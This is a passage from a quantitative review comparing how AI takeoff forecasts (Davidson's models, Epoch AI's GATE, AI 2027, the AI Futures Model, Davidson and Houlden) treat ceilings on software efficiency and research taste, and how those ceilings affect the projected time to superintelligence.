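One of Kokotajlo and Lifland's arguments suggests that a finite ceiling may be the wrong way to describe the limit. Davidson mainly measures software progress by how much less compute new algorithms need to match an old result. Another measure is how much more compute the old algorithms would need to match a new result. They think this second figure could be far larger, because some old methods might never reach the new capability with any amount of compute. They compare this to chess, where Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years and still not match the best engines. If software progress includes jumps like that, efficiency relative to 2020 or 2025 algorithms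 could become infinite even though AI still had limits.

### What would happen if the forecast had a ceiling?

The AI 2027 scenario shows the progress multiplier rising to 1,000,000 by 2035. Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that it must level off somewhere, but say they put little effort into estimating where, because the story would be much the same if it stopped at 1,000.

The forecast's numbers support this. If the multiplier stopped rising at 1,000 and everything else stayed the same, the median path to superintelligence would take about three days longer. If it stopped at 250, the delay would be under three months. Only a much lower plateau would delay superintelligence substantially. If the multiplier stopped at 25, going from superhuman coder to superintelligence would take about five years.

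But this calculation leaves the human-only years unchanged. A ceiling on research ability would also make each further improvement harder to find as AI approached it.

AI capability can be measured in steps the size of the gap between the company's median researcher and its best. A superhuman researcher is one step above the median, a superintelligent researcher is three, and superintelligence is 5.5. If each step multiplies research taste by 3.25, superintelligence requires about 200 times the taste of the best human. A hard cap on taste anywhere above that level would not change the median forecast.

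Gradual damping has a larger effect. The table below adds the damping factor from Davidson's model and GATE, with headroom measured from the median researcher. It keeps the forecast's multipliers and its five years for the first step. For the final jump, it uses 1.25, the forecast's value before its adjustment for declining returns, to avoid counting those returns twice.

| Maximum research taste relative to the best human | Human-only years, superhuman to superintelligent researcher | Human-only years, superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | Calendar time, superhuman coder to superintelligence |
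|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 19 | 59 | 9 months |
| 1,000,000 times | 23 | 130 | 12 months |
| 10,000 times | 26 | 230 | 14 months |
| 1,000 times | 29 | 600 | 22 months |
| 300 times | 32 | 4,600 | Nearly 9 years |
| 100 times | 39 | Never | Never |

A ceiling of 10,000 or more adds a few months to takeoff. A ceiling of 1,000, the lowest value the authors consider likely, more than doubles its length. If the ceiling is somewhat lower than that, reaching superintelligence takes either many years or more compute. The exact ceiling therefore matters if it is within a factor of ten or so of the level needed for superintelligence. The early milestones hardly change, because AI reaches them while most of the room for improvement remains.

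This is a rough calculation for one set of median inputs. It also treats research taste as a measure of general research ability, as the AI 2027 takeoff forecast does beyond the human range.

### Could compute for experiments stop progress first?

Some critics think progress would slow long before software reached any ceiling. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI argue that returns to software research are probably near or below 1 after accounting for experiments and data. Even if returns started above 1, Erdil and Barnett expect them to fall below it soon, limiting a software explosion to less than a tenfold gain in efficiency. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that returns start much higher than Epoch AI thinks and will probably stay well above 1. Their reply relies on the argument that efficiency figures leave out much of the benefit of new capabilities, which is hard to test because few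 measurements of that benefit exist.

The forecast does allow for scarce compute when it sets the progress multipliers. Researchers who work 30 times as fast have only a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of their own work. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that a tenfold cut in compute would reduce their speed to 60% of its current level. The forecast lowers this to 40%, because work at frontier companies uses more compute, and extrapolates to 22% for a thirtyfold cut. Researchers who think 30 times as fast would therefore make progress about 7 times as fast. The 22% is a small arithmetic error, since the forecast's formula gives 26%, which would raise the speed-up to nearly 8.

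Further adjustments for extra copies, greater skill and a lack of diversity bring the multiplier for a superhuman researcher to 26. A survey of five current or former employees of frontier companies led to a figure of 24, and the takeoff forecast settles on 25. Both calculations include the same factor of 2.5 for raising everyone to the level of the best researcher, which makes their agreement less reassuring. Another method, which multiplied separate estimates of each way that AI could help, gave 417, which the forecast rejects as too high.

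The lowest answer in the poll was that a tenfold cut in compute would reduce speed to 20%. With that figure, the multiplier for a superhuman researcher would fall from 25 to about 10. If the later multipliers fell in proportion, the median path to superintelligence would take about 21 months instead of 10. On this evidence, a shortage of compute would delay superintelligence but not prevent it. But the later multipliers assume that better taste keeps making each experiment more valuable at the same rate as within the human range, which nobody has tested.

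A related objection appeals to Amdahl's Law, which says that the parts of a process that can't go faster limit the speed of the whole. If AI can't speed up a task that takes 10% of researchers' time, research can go at most ten times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that AI could choose better experiments, and so need fewer of them. Even if running experiments took half of researchers' time and never got any faster, much better choices could more than double the rate of progress. That is correct, but the size of the gain again depends on how much research taste can improve.

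### Does the timelines forecast slow down after 2028?

The date of the superhuman coder comes from a separate model, which does include a slowdown. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) halve the human-driven rate of algorithmic progress if no superhuman coder exists by about 2028, because they expect the number of human researchers to grow more slowly from then on. They also halve the growth of compute from 2029, when developers may struggle to keep increasing investment.

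Neither change is a software ceiling. The slowdown begins on a date, whatever level software has reached, and it doesn't get stronger as software improves. It also matters less as AI takes on more of the research. If v is the rate of algorithmic progress relative to progress by humans alone, the model replaces it with

√(0.5v × (v − 0.5))

When humans do all the work, v is 1 and progress slows by half. When AI has tripled the rate, it slows by 35%.

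*Comments on AI 2027* records an objection that the forecast's halved rates of progress after 2028 are still too fast, because algorithms keep improving by a factor of 1.5 a year even though AI companies might run out of investors. Lifland replied that the halved rates were quick guesses and that changing them would have little effect on the median, but that the doubt was a good reason to keep a long upper tail. At a factor of 1.5 a year, human-driven progress would pass GATE's default ceiling in the mid-2040s and keep going.

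The April 2025 version also left out the fishing-out effect. Lifland explained to AXRP that it assumed AI which doubled the speed of research would double the rate of software progress. In May 2025 he changed the model so that each doubling of total research effort gives the same amount of progress. *Timelines Forecast* reports that this pushed the median date for a superhuman coder back by 13 months in one version and 8 months in the other. Under the new rule, progress gets harder over time but has no maximum, as with the power law in the takeoff forecast.

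## How does the AI Futures Model, which replaced the AI 2027 forecasts, handle the limit?

The AI Futures Model has no maximum on software efficiency either. It limits research taste instead, so AI researchers eventually stop getting much better at choosing and interpreting experiments. But they still make discoveries, and in the model's equations those discoveries raise software efficiency forever.

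The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, introduced the model in *AI Futures Model* (2025) and reports that the limit on taste usually has little effect on how long it takes to reach superintelligence. That time depends more on whether AI's taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. In the median case, taste improves slightly too slowly to keep up, so progress slows down unless the company keeps adding compute.

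### From experiments to effective compute

The model simulates a leading AI company, which divides its compute in fixed proportions among training, experiments and AI coders. Software efficiency, S, follows the same kind of growth law as in GATE, but with a more detailed account of research. Leaving out a constant, the equation is

growth rate of S = T × X × S^(−β)

T is the company's research taste, X is its experiment throughput (how much experimental work it gets done), and β has the same role as GATE's φ. The median β is 0.315, so if taste and throughput stay the same, each doubling of software efficiency lowers the growth rate by 20%.

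Throughput depends on experiment compute, C, and on coding labour, L, which includes both human and AI coders:

X = [α × C^(0.65ρ) + (1 − α) × L^(0.5ρ)]^(1/ρ)

The weight α sets the relative importance of compute and coding. Both have diminishing returns. Ten times as much experiment compute counts as about 4.5 times as much, and ten times as many coders count as about 3.2 times as many. The median value of ρ is −0.155, and because it is negative, extra coding can't fully make up for a shortage of compute.

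Taste measures how much the company learns from each experiment it chooses. The median researcher has a taste of 1, and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations higher, has a taste of 3.7. Each standard deviation therefore multiplies taste by about 1.5. A survey of twelve people gives some support for a constant multiplier within the human range, because their answers implied about the same gain per standard deviation near the top as across the whole upper half.

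AI's taste rises by a fixed number of standard deviations for each order of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute. AIs replace the researchers they surpass, and the company's taste is the average taste of everyone who remains. This average rises slowly while AIs replace the weakest researchers, then faster once the company relies on AI's judgement. Better software increases effective compute, which improves taste, and better taste speeds up software research.

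### Which quantities have a maximum?

| Quantity | Does the model limit it? | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency | No | None |
| AI's research taste | Yes, growth slows at high levels | No figure in the announcement |
| Speed of research with unlimited coding labour and fixed experiment compute | Yes | 2 to 201 times the current speed (90% interval) |
| Share of coding tasks AI can do | Yes | All of them |

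The announcement describes the end of takeoff as a gradual approach to the limits of intelligence, but it doesn't give a number for the limit on taste or an argument for where that limit should be. The limit on coding comes from the compute needed to run experiments. Even if coders were free and worked instantly, the company would still have to wait for experiment results.

None of these limits stops software efficiency from rising. Suppose taste has reached its maximum, the company adds no chips, and software efficiency is initially growing fast enough to double in a month. Growth then slows as ideas get harder to find, but with the median β, efficiency still rises about 60-fold in the first year, 36,000-fold in ten years and nearly 50 million-fold in a century. A software ceiling would require another term in the growth equation, such as the damping factor in GATE.

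### Why progress accelerates or fades

If AI's taste improves quickly enough, progress accelerates even without extra chips or better coding. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity. Whether it occurs depends on how β compares with another exponent, m, the number of doublings of taste for each doubling of effective compute.

The median m is 0.248. On a fixed stock of chips, doubling software efficiency therefore improves taste by about 19%, while fishing out lowers the growth rate by 20%. Together they leave software growing about 4.5% more slowly after each doubling. Taste takes about four doublings of software to double, and by then the slowdown has added up to about 20%. In general, each doubling of taste takes b times as long as the one before, where

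b = 2^(β/m − 1)

The median b is 1.2. In 38% of simulations b is below 1, so doublings keep getting faster. In 17% it is below 0.7, which is roughly the median in the AI 2027 takeoff forecast. The ratio m/β, which corresponds to the returns parameter r in that forecast, is 0.79 in the new model's median case, compared with 2.77 and 1.56 in the old one.

Most of the change comes from a lower estimate of how fast AI's taste improves. The AI Futures Project based the new estimate on how quickly AIs had moved through the human range on various measures. This is better evidence than the intuitions behind the old estimate, but the project still had to use it to estimate progress beyond the human range.

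Takeoff can still be fast when b is above 1. Going from the taste of the best human researcher to that of a superintelligent AI researcher takes about 3.8 doublings. If the first doubling takes three months, together they take about 15 months when b is 1.2 and about seven when b is 0.7. A b above 1 matters more when more doublings are needed or the first is already slow.

The model also prevents b from falling below 0.5, no matter how quickly taste improves. This limit hardly restrains the fastest runs, because if each doubling took half as long as the last, infinitely many doublings would finish in twice the time the first one took.

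### How more compute keeps progress going

A growing supply of compute can sustain progress when better taste alone can't. More compute lets the company run more experiments, and larger training runs produce AIs with better taste. Suppose coding is so abundant that only compute limits experiments. If m is less than β, software eventually grows by

(m + 0.65) / (β − m)

With the median values, software improves by about 13 OOMs for each OOM of compute. The ratio is this high because m and β are close together. It can't hold for long, since those gains would also improve taste more than a thousandfold, and taste must eventually reach its limit. Once taste stops improving, the ratio falls to 0.65/β, or about two OOMs of software for each OOM of compute.

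The limit on taste may therefore matter a great deal in the long run, even if it barely changes the date of superintelligence. It determines whether extra chips bring modest or enormous further software progress. It still doesn't set a final value for software efficiency.

Compute also matters in the model's simulations. When one of the modellers used two different settings to delay full automation of coding until about the start of 2040, the takeoff from there to superintelligence lasted a little over four years in both cases. With a shorter delay, it had lasted 2.7 years. This is probably because compute grows more slowly in later years, so a later takeoff gets less help from new chips.

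### How much software progress does superintelligence require?

The announcement doesn't report how far software efficiency rises between full coding automation and superintelligence, but the published parameters allow a rough estimate. As in AI 2027, a superintelligent AI researcher is three times as far above the median researcher as the best human is. If the best researcher has a taste of 3.7, the AI needs a taste of 3.7³, or about 51. With an m of 0.248, going from 3.7 to 51 takes 4.6 OOMs of effective compute.

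In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project published newer estimates of taste from Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and their colleague Brendan Halstead. The table below scales the December value of m in proportion to these estimates and keeps β at 0.315.

| Estimates | Taste of the best researcher | Rate of AI taste improvement (model's units) | Length of each taste doubling relative to the last (b) | Effective compute from best human to superintelligent researcher |
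|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before the update | 3.7 | 2.1 | 1.21 | 4.6 OOMs |
| Lifland, after the update | 4 | 2.3 | 1.07 | 4.2 OOMs |
| Halstead | 4.35 | 2.69 | 0.92 | 3.6 OOMs |
| Kokotajlo | 4 | 3 | 0.89 | 3.2 OOMs |

The three forecasters' estimates of taste are fairly close, but they fall on both sides of the threshold for a taste-only singularity. Small changes in the estimates therefore determine whether the model projects software progress to speed up or slow down on a fixed stock of chips.

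The distance from full coding automation is greater, because AI that can do all the coding may still have worse taste than the best researchers. In Kokotajlo's default simulation, AIs reach the taste of the company's median researcher within about a year of automating coding. Starting from that level increases the distance by half, to roughly five to seven OOMs. If training compute grows tenfold in the meantime, software has to supply one OOM less.

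Superintelligence, which requires a similar lead at nearly all cognitive tasks, probably takes more. The AI Futures Project says its conversion from research ability to general ability is very rough, so a precise figure would mean little. The estimate also ignores the limit on taste, which would lengthen the final part of the climb.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, projects gains of a similar size. In its model, AI becomes 1,000 to 10 million times as efficient by 2035, a gain of three to seven OOMs. This is only a loose check, because the range covers a fixed period rather than the distance between two milestones.

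### The published takeoff results

With Lifland's December settings, the model gives a 26% chance that superintelligence arrives within a year of full coding automation and a 43% chance within three years. The median simulation takes about five years. The fastest runs go from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence in months. In others, the software explosion dies out before superintelligence, and the company needs more compute to get there.

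The model's median takeoff is slower than the AI 2027 forecast's, but its results are less extreme. It gives a 38% chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the old median. It also gives less weight to superintelligence taking many decades, because it assumes the company's compute keeps growing instead of staying at its 2027 level.

Both Lifland and Kokotajlo expect a faster takeoff than the model predicts. Lifland raised the chance of superintelligence within three years from 43% to 60%, which brought the median down to about two years. Kokotajlo's median was 1.5 years. Lifland's main reasons were that the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy, and that AI companies could switch to research that needs less compute.

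Physical and algorithmic limits are a small part of the AI Futures Project's list of the model's weaknesses. The project left the limits of intelligence out of its analysis of b for simplicity, on the grounds that they usually slow the path to superintelligence only somewhat. That seems reasonable if the limit on taste is far above 51, but the announcement gives no figure with the claim, so its readers can't check how far above 51 the limit is.

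Kokotajlo also wants to check whether the model leaves out something about the conditions for a software-only singularity, in which software progress keeps accelerating without extra compute. He wants to compare those conditions with soft upper bounds such as copying human brains into software. Another concern is the time taken by research steps that must happen in sequence. The model assumes that experiment compute will be the bottleneck, so it could leave out a delay that more chips wouldn't fix.

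### What changed in 2026

The 2026 updates moved the expected date of full coding automation earlier, but their listed changes didn't include a software ceiling. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, mainly because coding had progressed faster than they expected.

*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) acknowledges that the model had ignored the time needed to retrain AIs with new algorithms during takeoff, a weakness it shared with Davidson's model. The updated version simulates the leading model's training run, so a discovery improves AI only after the company has used it in training. This limits how quickly software gains can build on each other, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely, but it does not limit how large the gains can eventually become.

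The same update raised Lifland's estimates of research taste because of a forthcoming evaluation from P-Zero Research. Preliminary results suggest that Anthropic's Opus 5 matches expert humans at research taste on tasks with checkable answers. If that holds for research in general, AI has already covered much of the human range. But it would be only weak evidence about the limit on taste, which is somewhere above that range.

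Halstead made two further adjustments outside the model, which change the length of takeoff directly and leave the software equations as they are. The first caps the time from full coding automation to AI that matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task. The cap is equally likely to be two years, five years, ten years or infinite, and is a proxy for the automation of hardware research. The second sets a six-month minimum for the same period in a random quarter of simulations, in case research has bottlenecks that the model leaves out.

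### How the method differs from Davidson's and GATE's

The AI Futures Project thinks trends in AI performance are now better evidence about the AGI training requirement than the brain comparisons Davidson and Epoch AI used. The December model estimated the effective compute needed to automate coding by extrapolating METR's time horizon, which measures how long the coding tasks that AI can complete would take a human.

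Taking the requirement from coding tasks also removes one reason for using the brain to set a software ceiling, because such a requirement has no counterpart to the brain's lifetime computation. The announcement's comparison of the models doesn't discuss the ceilings in Davidson's model and GATE, even though software provides most of the progress towards AGI in most of its own simulations.

METR, whose own model has 8 parameters, criticises the AI Futures Model for having 33 and for relying too heavily on time horizons. Changing one assumption, whether the time horizon trend speeds up, could move the forecast for full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. The later 2026 update gives more weight to how much AI speeds up software engineers and also uses AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, although the same forecasters chose the inputs for each.

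The AI Futures Project notes that neither Davidson nor Epoch AI claims to model the period after full research automation well. For that period, it compares its approach mainly with *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by Davidson and Tom Houlden. That paper starts from trends in how much compute AI needs for a given result and converts other gains into extra parallel workers. The AI Futures Project considers research taste a more natural measure, and its model can also account for a growing supply of compute.

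Davidson and Houlden are more optimistic about returns. Their median is 1.2, and they give about a 60% chance that progress keeps accelerating after the initial boost from automated research, compared with the AI Futures Model's 38% chance of a taste-only singularity. They also expect that, if a company first automates AI research with a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP, training could become about four orders of magnitude more efficient before AI learned as efficiently as a person, with further gains possible. The AI Futures Model has no equivalent estimate of how much software can still improve.

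## How do the ceilings compare on one scale, and why do they differ?

Measured from the algorithms of early 2025, the published software ceilings range from four orders of magnitude (OOMs) in GATE to about 14 in Davidson's latest work. Davidson's 2023 ceiling is about ten. The highest ceiling is about ten billion times the lowest. Better measurements would close little of that gap, because GATE's default is a guess at how much more progress is likely, while Davidson's estimates are guesses at how much is possible.

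| Model or estimate | Stated ceiling | Baseline | Headroom from 2025 | Basis | Form of the limit | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's 2023 model | 12 OOMs, by Epoch AI's account | 2020 algorithms | About 10 OOMs | Computation of a human lifetime | Returns fall steadily to zero | Slows growth; not reached before AGI; probably small effect on takeoff length |
| GATE | 4 OOMs | 2025 algorithms | 4 OOMs | Another decade like the last | Damping factor | Slows growth early; not reached for decades; delays full automation by months or by years, depending on φ |
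| AI 2027 takeoff forecast | None | None | Unlimited | Limits thought to be far above human ability | None | No |
| AI Futures Model | None on software | None | Unlimited | No figure given for its limit on research taste | Taste grows more slowly at high levels | Limit on taste usually has little effect on the date of superintelligence |
| Forethought | About 12 OOMs (9 to 15) | A future "GPT-6" | About 13 to 14 OOMs | Human lifetime, plus gains beyond the brain | Not part of a simulation | Not tested |
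| Davidson and Houlden | 11 OOMs (6 to 16) | First AI to automate AI research | About 14 OOMs (9 to 19) | Human lifetime, plus gains beyond the brain | Returns fall steadily to zero | Slows growth; changes the headline result if returns are high |

### Restating a ceiling from 2025

To restate a ceiling from a later year, one subtracts the progress that developers have made since its baseline. For Davidson's 2023 model,

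headroom in 2025 = 12 − 5 × (OOMs of software progress a year)

If software improved by 0.4 OOM a year between 2020 and 2025, the rate Epoch AI uses for past progress, developers gained two OOMs and ten remain. If it improved threefold a year, they gained 2.4 and 9.6 remain. Tenfold a year would leave seven, and fiftyfold would leave 3.5, which is below GATE's ceiling. The two ceilings would be equal if software had improved fortyfold a year.

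Rates that high are unlikely for the whole period. Ho and colleagues estimated a rate of about threefold a year for language models up to 2023, and the tenfold figure describes recent progress. Nine to eleven OOMs of headroom is therefore a reasonable reading of Davidson's ceiling.

### Does GATE mix its baselines?

GATE appears to use different baseline years for effective compute and the AGI training requirement. Epoch AI measures effective compute relative to the start of the simulation in 2025, but takes the requirement of 10³⁶·⁵ FLOP from Cotra's 2020 report, which estimated it for 2020 algorithms. Neither the documentation nor *GATE* subtracts the algorithmic progress made between 2020 and 2025.

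The starting point, by contrast, is the 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Google DeepMind used to train Gemini Ultra, measured in 2025 units with no multiplier for software. GATE's planner therefore has to get from a figure in 2025 units to one in 2020 units.

At 0.4 OOM a year, the correction lowers the requirement to 10³⁴·⁵ FLOP and shortens the distance from 10.8 OOMs to 8.8. If software reached its ceiling and developers used all the extra inference the model allows, full automation would take a training run of 10²⁸ physical FLOP instead of 10³⁰.

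The correction also makes the ceiling less important, because full automation comes sooner and damping has less time to build up. With constant research spending and a φ of 0.32, the ceiling lowers software efficiency by a factor of 1.6 after ten years and 2.5 after twenty.

The upper end of GATE's range for the ceiling has the same problem. The documentation gives it as 10¹², which comes from Davidson's brain comparison. That comparison starts from 2020, so the figure should be about 10¹⁰ in GATE's units.

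The mix always errs towards later automation, although two OOMs are small compared with the uncertainty in the requirement. Epoch AI considers anything from 10³³ to 10⁴¹ FLOP plausible.

### Davidson's estimates from 2025

Davidson's later estimates treat the brain as a point on the way to the limit. All three can be written as one sum:

headroom = log₁₀(FLOP to train human-level AI with the baseline's algorithms) − 24 + room beyond the brain

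The 24 stands for the 10²⁴ FLOP of a human lifetime.

| Estimate | FLOP to train human-level AI | Gap to human learning | Room beyond the brain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's 2023 model | 10³⁶ | 12 OOMs | None | 12 OOMs |
| Forethought, March 2025 | 10²⁹ | 5 OOMs | 4 to 10 OOMs | 9 to 15 OOMs |
| Davidson and Houlden, August 2025 | 10²⁸ | 4 OOMs (2 to 6) | 4 to 10 OOMs | 6 to 16 OOMs |

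The first two estimates both come to about 12 OOMs, but this is a coincidence. The 2023 figure runs from 2020 algorithms to the efficiency of the human brain, while Forethought's starts from a model several years more advanced and continues well past the brain. That starting model, "GPT-6", was a projection that assumed training compute would grow as much between GPT-4 and GPT-6 as it had between GPT-2 and GPT-4. OpenAI had a model called GPT-6 Astra by September 2026, so the baseline corresponds to roughly that year, and counting from 2025 adds one or two OOMs.

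Davidson and Houlden get the room beyond the brain by listing ways in which AI could learn more efficiently than a person:

| Source of improvement | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Training on far more data than a person takes in | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Learning only what the job needs | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
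| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
| Better learning algorithms than evolution found | 3 to 30 times |
| Direct communication between copies | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplying the low figures gives about four OOMs, and multiplying the high ones gives 14. Davidson and Houlden lowered the top to ten because 14 seemed extremely high and some of the gains might overlap. If the seven gains were independent, they would be unlikely to all be low or all be high, and their product would most likely be between seven and eleven OOMs. The published range is therefore fairly cautious, given the list.

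The largest item depends on a doubtful analogy between brains and language models. According to the Chinchilla scaling rule, derived from experiments on language models, a model should train on about 20 pieces of text for each of its parameters. A brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ synapses but takes in only about 10⁹ data points in thirty years, counting one per second. If the rule held for brains, a smaller model trained on more data could match a brain with 4.5 OOMs less computation. Nobody knows whether it does, and Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the brain may follow a completely different rule.

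They also say that their limit describes how far capabilities could rise with a fixed amount of training compute, not how far the compute needed for human-level AI could fall. An 11-OOM reduction from 10²⁸ FLOP would leave 10¹⁷ FLOP, which a single Nvidia H100 can perform in under two minutes. In GATE, by contrast, software efficiency multiplies compute in the same way whether developers want a more capable system or one that needs less compute to train.

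### How the limit shapes Davidson and Houlden's results

The simulation in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* starts when a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. The company's compute then stays fixed. Software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. After that, each doubling of software changes the time needed for the next:

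next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Here r is the returns to software R&D, and p measures how much extra parallel researchers help. With the median p of 0.3, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.23 times as fast. As in Davidson's 2023 model, r falls by a constant amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the limit.

If r starts at the median of 1.2, it drops below 1 once software has used a sixth of its headroom, or 1.8 of the 11 OOMs. Progress speeds up until then and slows down afterwards. If r started at 3.6, the top of the range, progress would keep speeding up for almost eight OOMs.

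The table below shows how much AI progress software alone delivers in the first year, calculated from these equations with the median initial speed-up and p. The unit is a year of progress at the recent rate, which corresponds to about one order of magnitude of effective compute.

| Returns at the start | Limit 6 OOMs away | 11 OOMs | 16 OOMs | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years | Infinite after 11 months |
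| 2.4 | 6 years | 10 years | 15 years | Infinite after 3 months |

In the first row, the existence of a limit matters a great deal, but its level matters much less. Even a limit 30 OOMs away would allow only about seven years of progress. In the second row, software gets close to the limit within a year, so the limit largely determines the result.

In their simulations, Davidson and Houlden find about a 60% chance that software alone delivers at least three years of progress within one year, and about a 20% chance that it delivers at least ten. The limit alone rules out ten years of progress in 40% of the simulations, because Davidson and Houlden spread it evenly between 6 and 16 OOMs. They also conclude that AI progress won't be 30 times as fast over a year without a major change of paradigm, which follows directly from their assumption that the limit is at most 16 OOMs away.

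The limit also affects the starting value of r. Davidson and Houlden begin with an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, then double it because better training also makes AI more capable. Allowing for improvements made after the main training run raises it to about 4. They then lower it to 1.7 because compute isn't growing. Finally, they lower it to 1.2 because they assume that software is ten OOMs from its limit and will gain about three of those by 2030.

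With a limit 20 OOMs away, the last step would give about 1.45. With GATE's limit of four OOMs, it would give about 0.4, and software progress would slow from the moment AI took over the research. The choice of ceiling can therefore determine whether there is a software explosion.

Another version of the simulation starts from the AI of 2025 and increases automation gradually over five years. It assumes that the limit is 9 to 19 OOMs away and that returns start at 1.7. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%, though the higher returns and the higher limit both contribute to the rise. A version that includes the time needed to retrain AI systems gives almost the same results as the main one.

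Davidson and Houlden estimate that their model gives about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the median in the AI 2027 takeoff forecast. Their finite limit probably explains some of that difference, but the two models also start from different kinds of AI and measure progress differently.

### Why the ceilings differ

Davidson and Houlden's ceiling is ten OOMs higher than GATE's. They think software will gain about three OOMs between 2025 and the automation of AI research, and will then need four more to match human learning. Those seven OOMs already exceed GATE's ceiling by three. The remaining seven OOMs of the gap are the midpoint of Davidson and Houlden's range for improvement beyond the brain.

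The first three OOMs are easier to defend than the last seven, because they only bring AI level with the brain. The last seven depend on a list of improvements that nobody has made yet, so a modeller could reasonably accept the first three and reject the rest.

The models also differ in which methods the limit covers. The GATE paper restricts it to deep learning, whereas Davidson and Houlden include writing knowledge directly into a program instead of having the program learn it. However, they don't simulate a radical change of paradigm, which they say leads them to underestimate the chance of extreme outcomes. They also leave out the possibility that current methods stop improving soon after AI takes over the research.

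The ceilings also differ in whether they apply to training AI, running it or both. Davidson and Houlden estimate the limit for training. They also estimate that a fourfold gain in training efficiency makes running AI two to four times as efficient. Eleven OOMs of training efficiency would then mean between 5.5 and 11 OOMs of running efficiency. GATE applies a single number to both, which is one reason to expect its ceiling to be lower, but Epoch AI doesn't cite running efficiency as a reason for choosing four OOMs.

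The form of the limit matters less to the comparison, since Davidson's models and GATE all assume that each OOM gained makes further progress harder by the same amount. Davidson and Houlden warn that this assumption could be wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse far from the limit because further improvements need enormous experiments, or they might hold up until software is within an OOM of it. In the second case, even GATE's low ceiling would barely slow software progress for the first three OOMs.

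### How long would each ceiling last?

Epoch AI published the newest survey of measured software progress in February 2026. Two of the estimates it collects for language models are about threefold a year, while others are sixfold and sixteenfold. The ranges around them stretch from 1.5-fold to 200-fold. A simpler comparison, between GPT-3 and OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b, gives two- to fivefold a year. The two models were trained with the same amount of compute, but gpt-oss-20b did much better on a test of general knowledge.

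The survey's best guess of tenfold a year also allows for post-training, the tuning that follows the main training run. Good data on post-training are scarce. Early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, brought a roughly tenfold gain on some science and mathematics tests, but a single gain doesn't establish a yearly rate.

The next table shows when software would reach each ceiling at a steady rate of progress. Twofold and fiftyfold are the ends of the survey's 80% interval. The dates ignore damping and any speed-up from AI doing the research.

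| Ceiling | Twofold a year | Threefold | Tenfold | Fiftyfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GATE: 4 OOMs from the start of 2025 | 2038 | 2033 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Davidson's 2023 model: 12 OOMs from the start of 2020 | 2059 | 2045 | 2032 | 2027 |
| Forethought: 12 OOMs from September 2026 | 2066 | 2051 | 2038 | 2033 |
| Davidson and Houlden: 14 OOMs from August 2025 | 2072 | 2054 | 2039 | 2033 |

The uncertainty about the rate matters as much as the disagreement about the ceiling. At a given rate, the date for the highest ceiling is 6 to 34 years later than for the lowest. For a given ceiling, the date is 11 to 39 years earlier with fiftyfold progress than with twofold progress.

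If software efficiency grew tenfold a year, it would be 100 times higher at the end of 2026 than two years earlier, and developers would have used half of GATE's headroom. The simplified GATE calculation with constant research spending gives only a threefold gain over the same period, less than the fourfold gain at the low end of the survey's interval. Epoch AI discounts progress on benchmarks, so it deliberately made GATE start slowly. But if the benchmarks are even roughly right, either the default ceiling is too low or damping should already be slowing progress considerably.

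A rate of tenfold a year may also overstate how fast researchers find better algorithms. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which is almost six years older and has a fairly similar design. The survey suggests that much of the gain came from better data and some from designs that improve efficiency more in larger training runs.

Both explanations matter for the ceilings. GATE bases its ceiling partly on proven lower bounds on the running time of algorithms, but those bounds don't limit gains from better data. And if gains depend on the size of the training run, so does the ceiling. By the survey's extrapolation, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM exceeds 20,000-fold at 10²³ FLOP, which is more than GATE's ceiling. A company that couldn't enlarge its training runs might have much less room for efficiency gains than any of these estimates suggest.

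### Are the limits more than guesses?

Davidson and Houlden call the distance to the limit a "massive remaining uncertainty", and Epoch AI acknowledges similar uncertainty in GATE. The obvious objection to their ranges is that they have no firm upper end. If better teaching material could make learning 300 times as efficient, it is hard to see what rules out 3,000 times. Known physical limits on computation don't supply an upper end, because they restrict how many operations a chip can perform, not how much a system can learn from each one.

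The objection is strong against the upper ends of the ranges and weaker against the lower ends. Anyone who accepts the estimate of the brain's computation and the figure of 10²⁸ FLOP for the first AI to automate AI research has reason to expect about four OOMs of headroom after that AI arrives. Without a similar reason to expect the gains beyond the brain's efficiency, the range should probably be wider than 6 to 16 OOMs.

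Past gains give some reason to doubt the higher figures. The largest measured gain in training efficiency that Davidson and Houlden know of is about two OOMs in three years, for matching GPT-2. Estimates of 6 to 16 OOMs extrapolate far beyond anything researchers have observed, though gains that large may still be possible because modern AI research is young.

Agreement between the estimates is weak evidence that they are right, because they share sources and advisers. Every brain-based estimate uses Cotra's figure of 10²⁴ FLOP, so if that figure were wrong by two OOMs, all of those ceilings would move together. Davidson thanks Erdil and Besiroglu, who later worked on GATE, and Kokotajlo and Lifland of AI 2027 in *Takeoff speeds report*, his account of the 2023 model.

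### Would experiments stop progress first?

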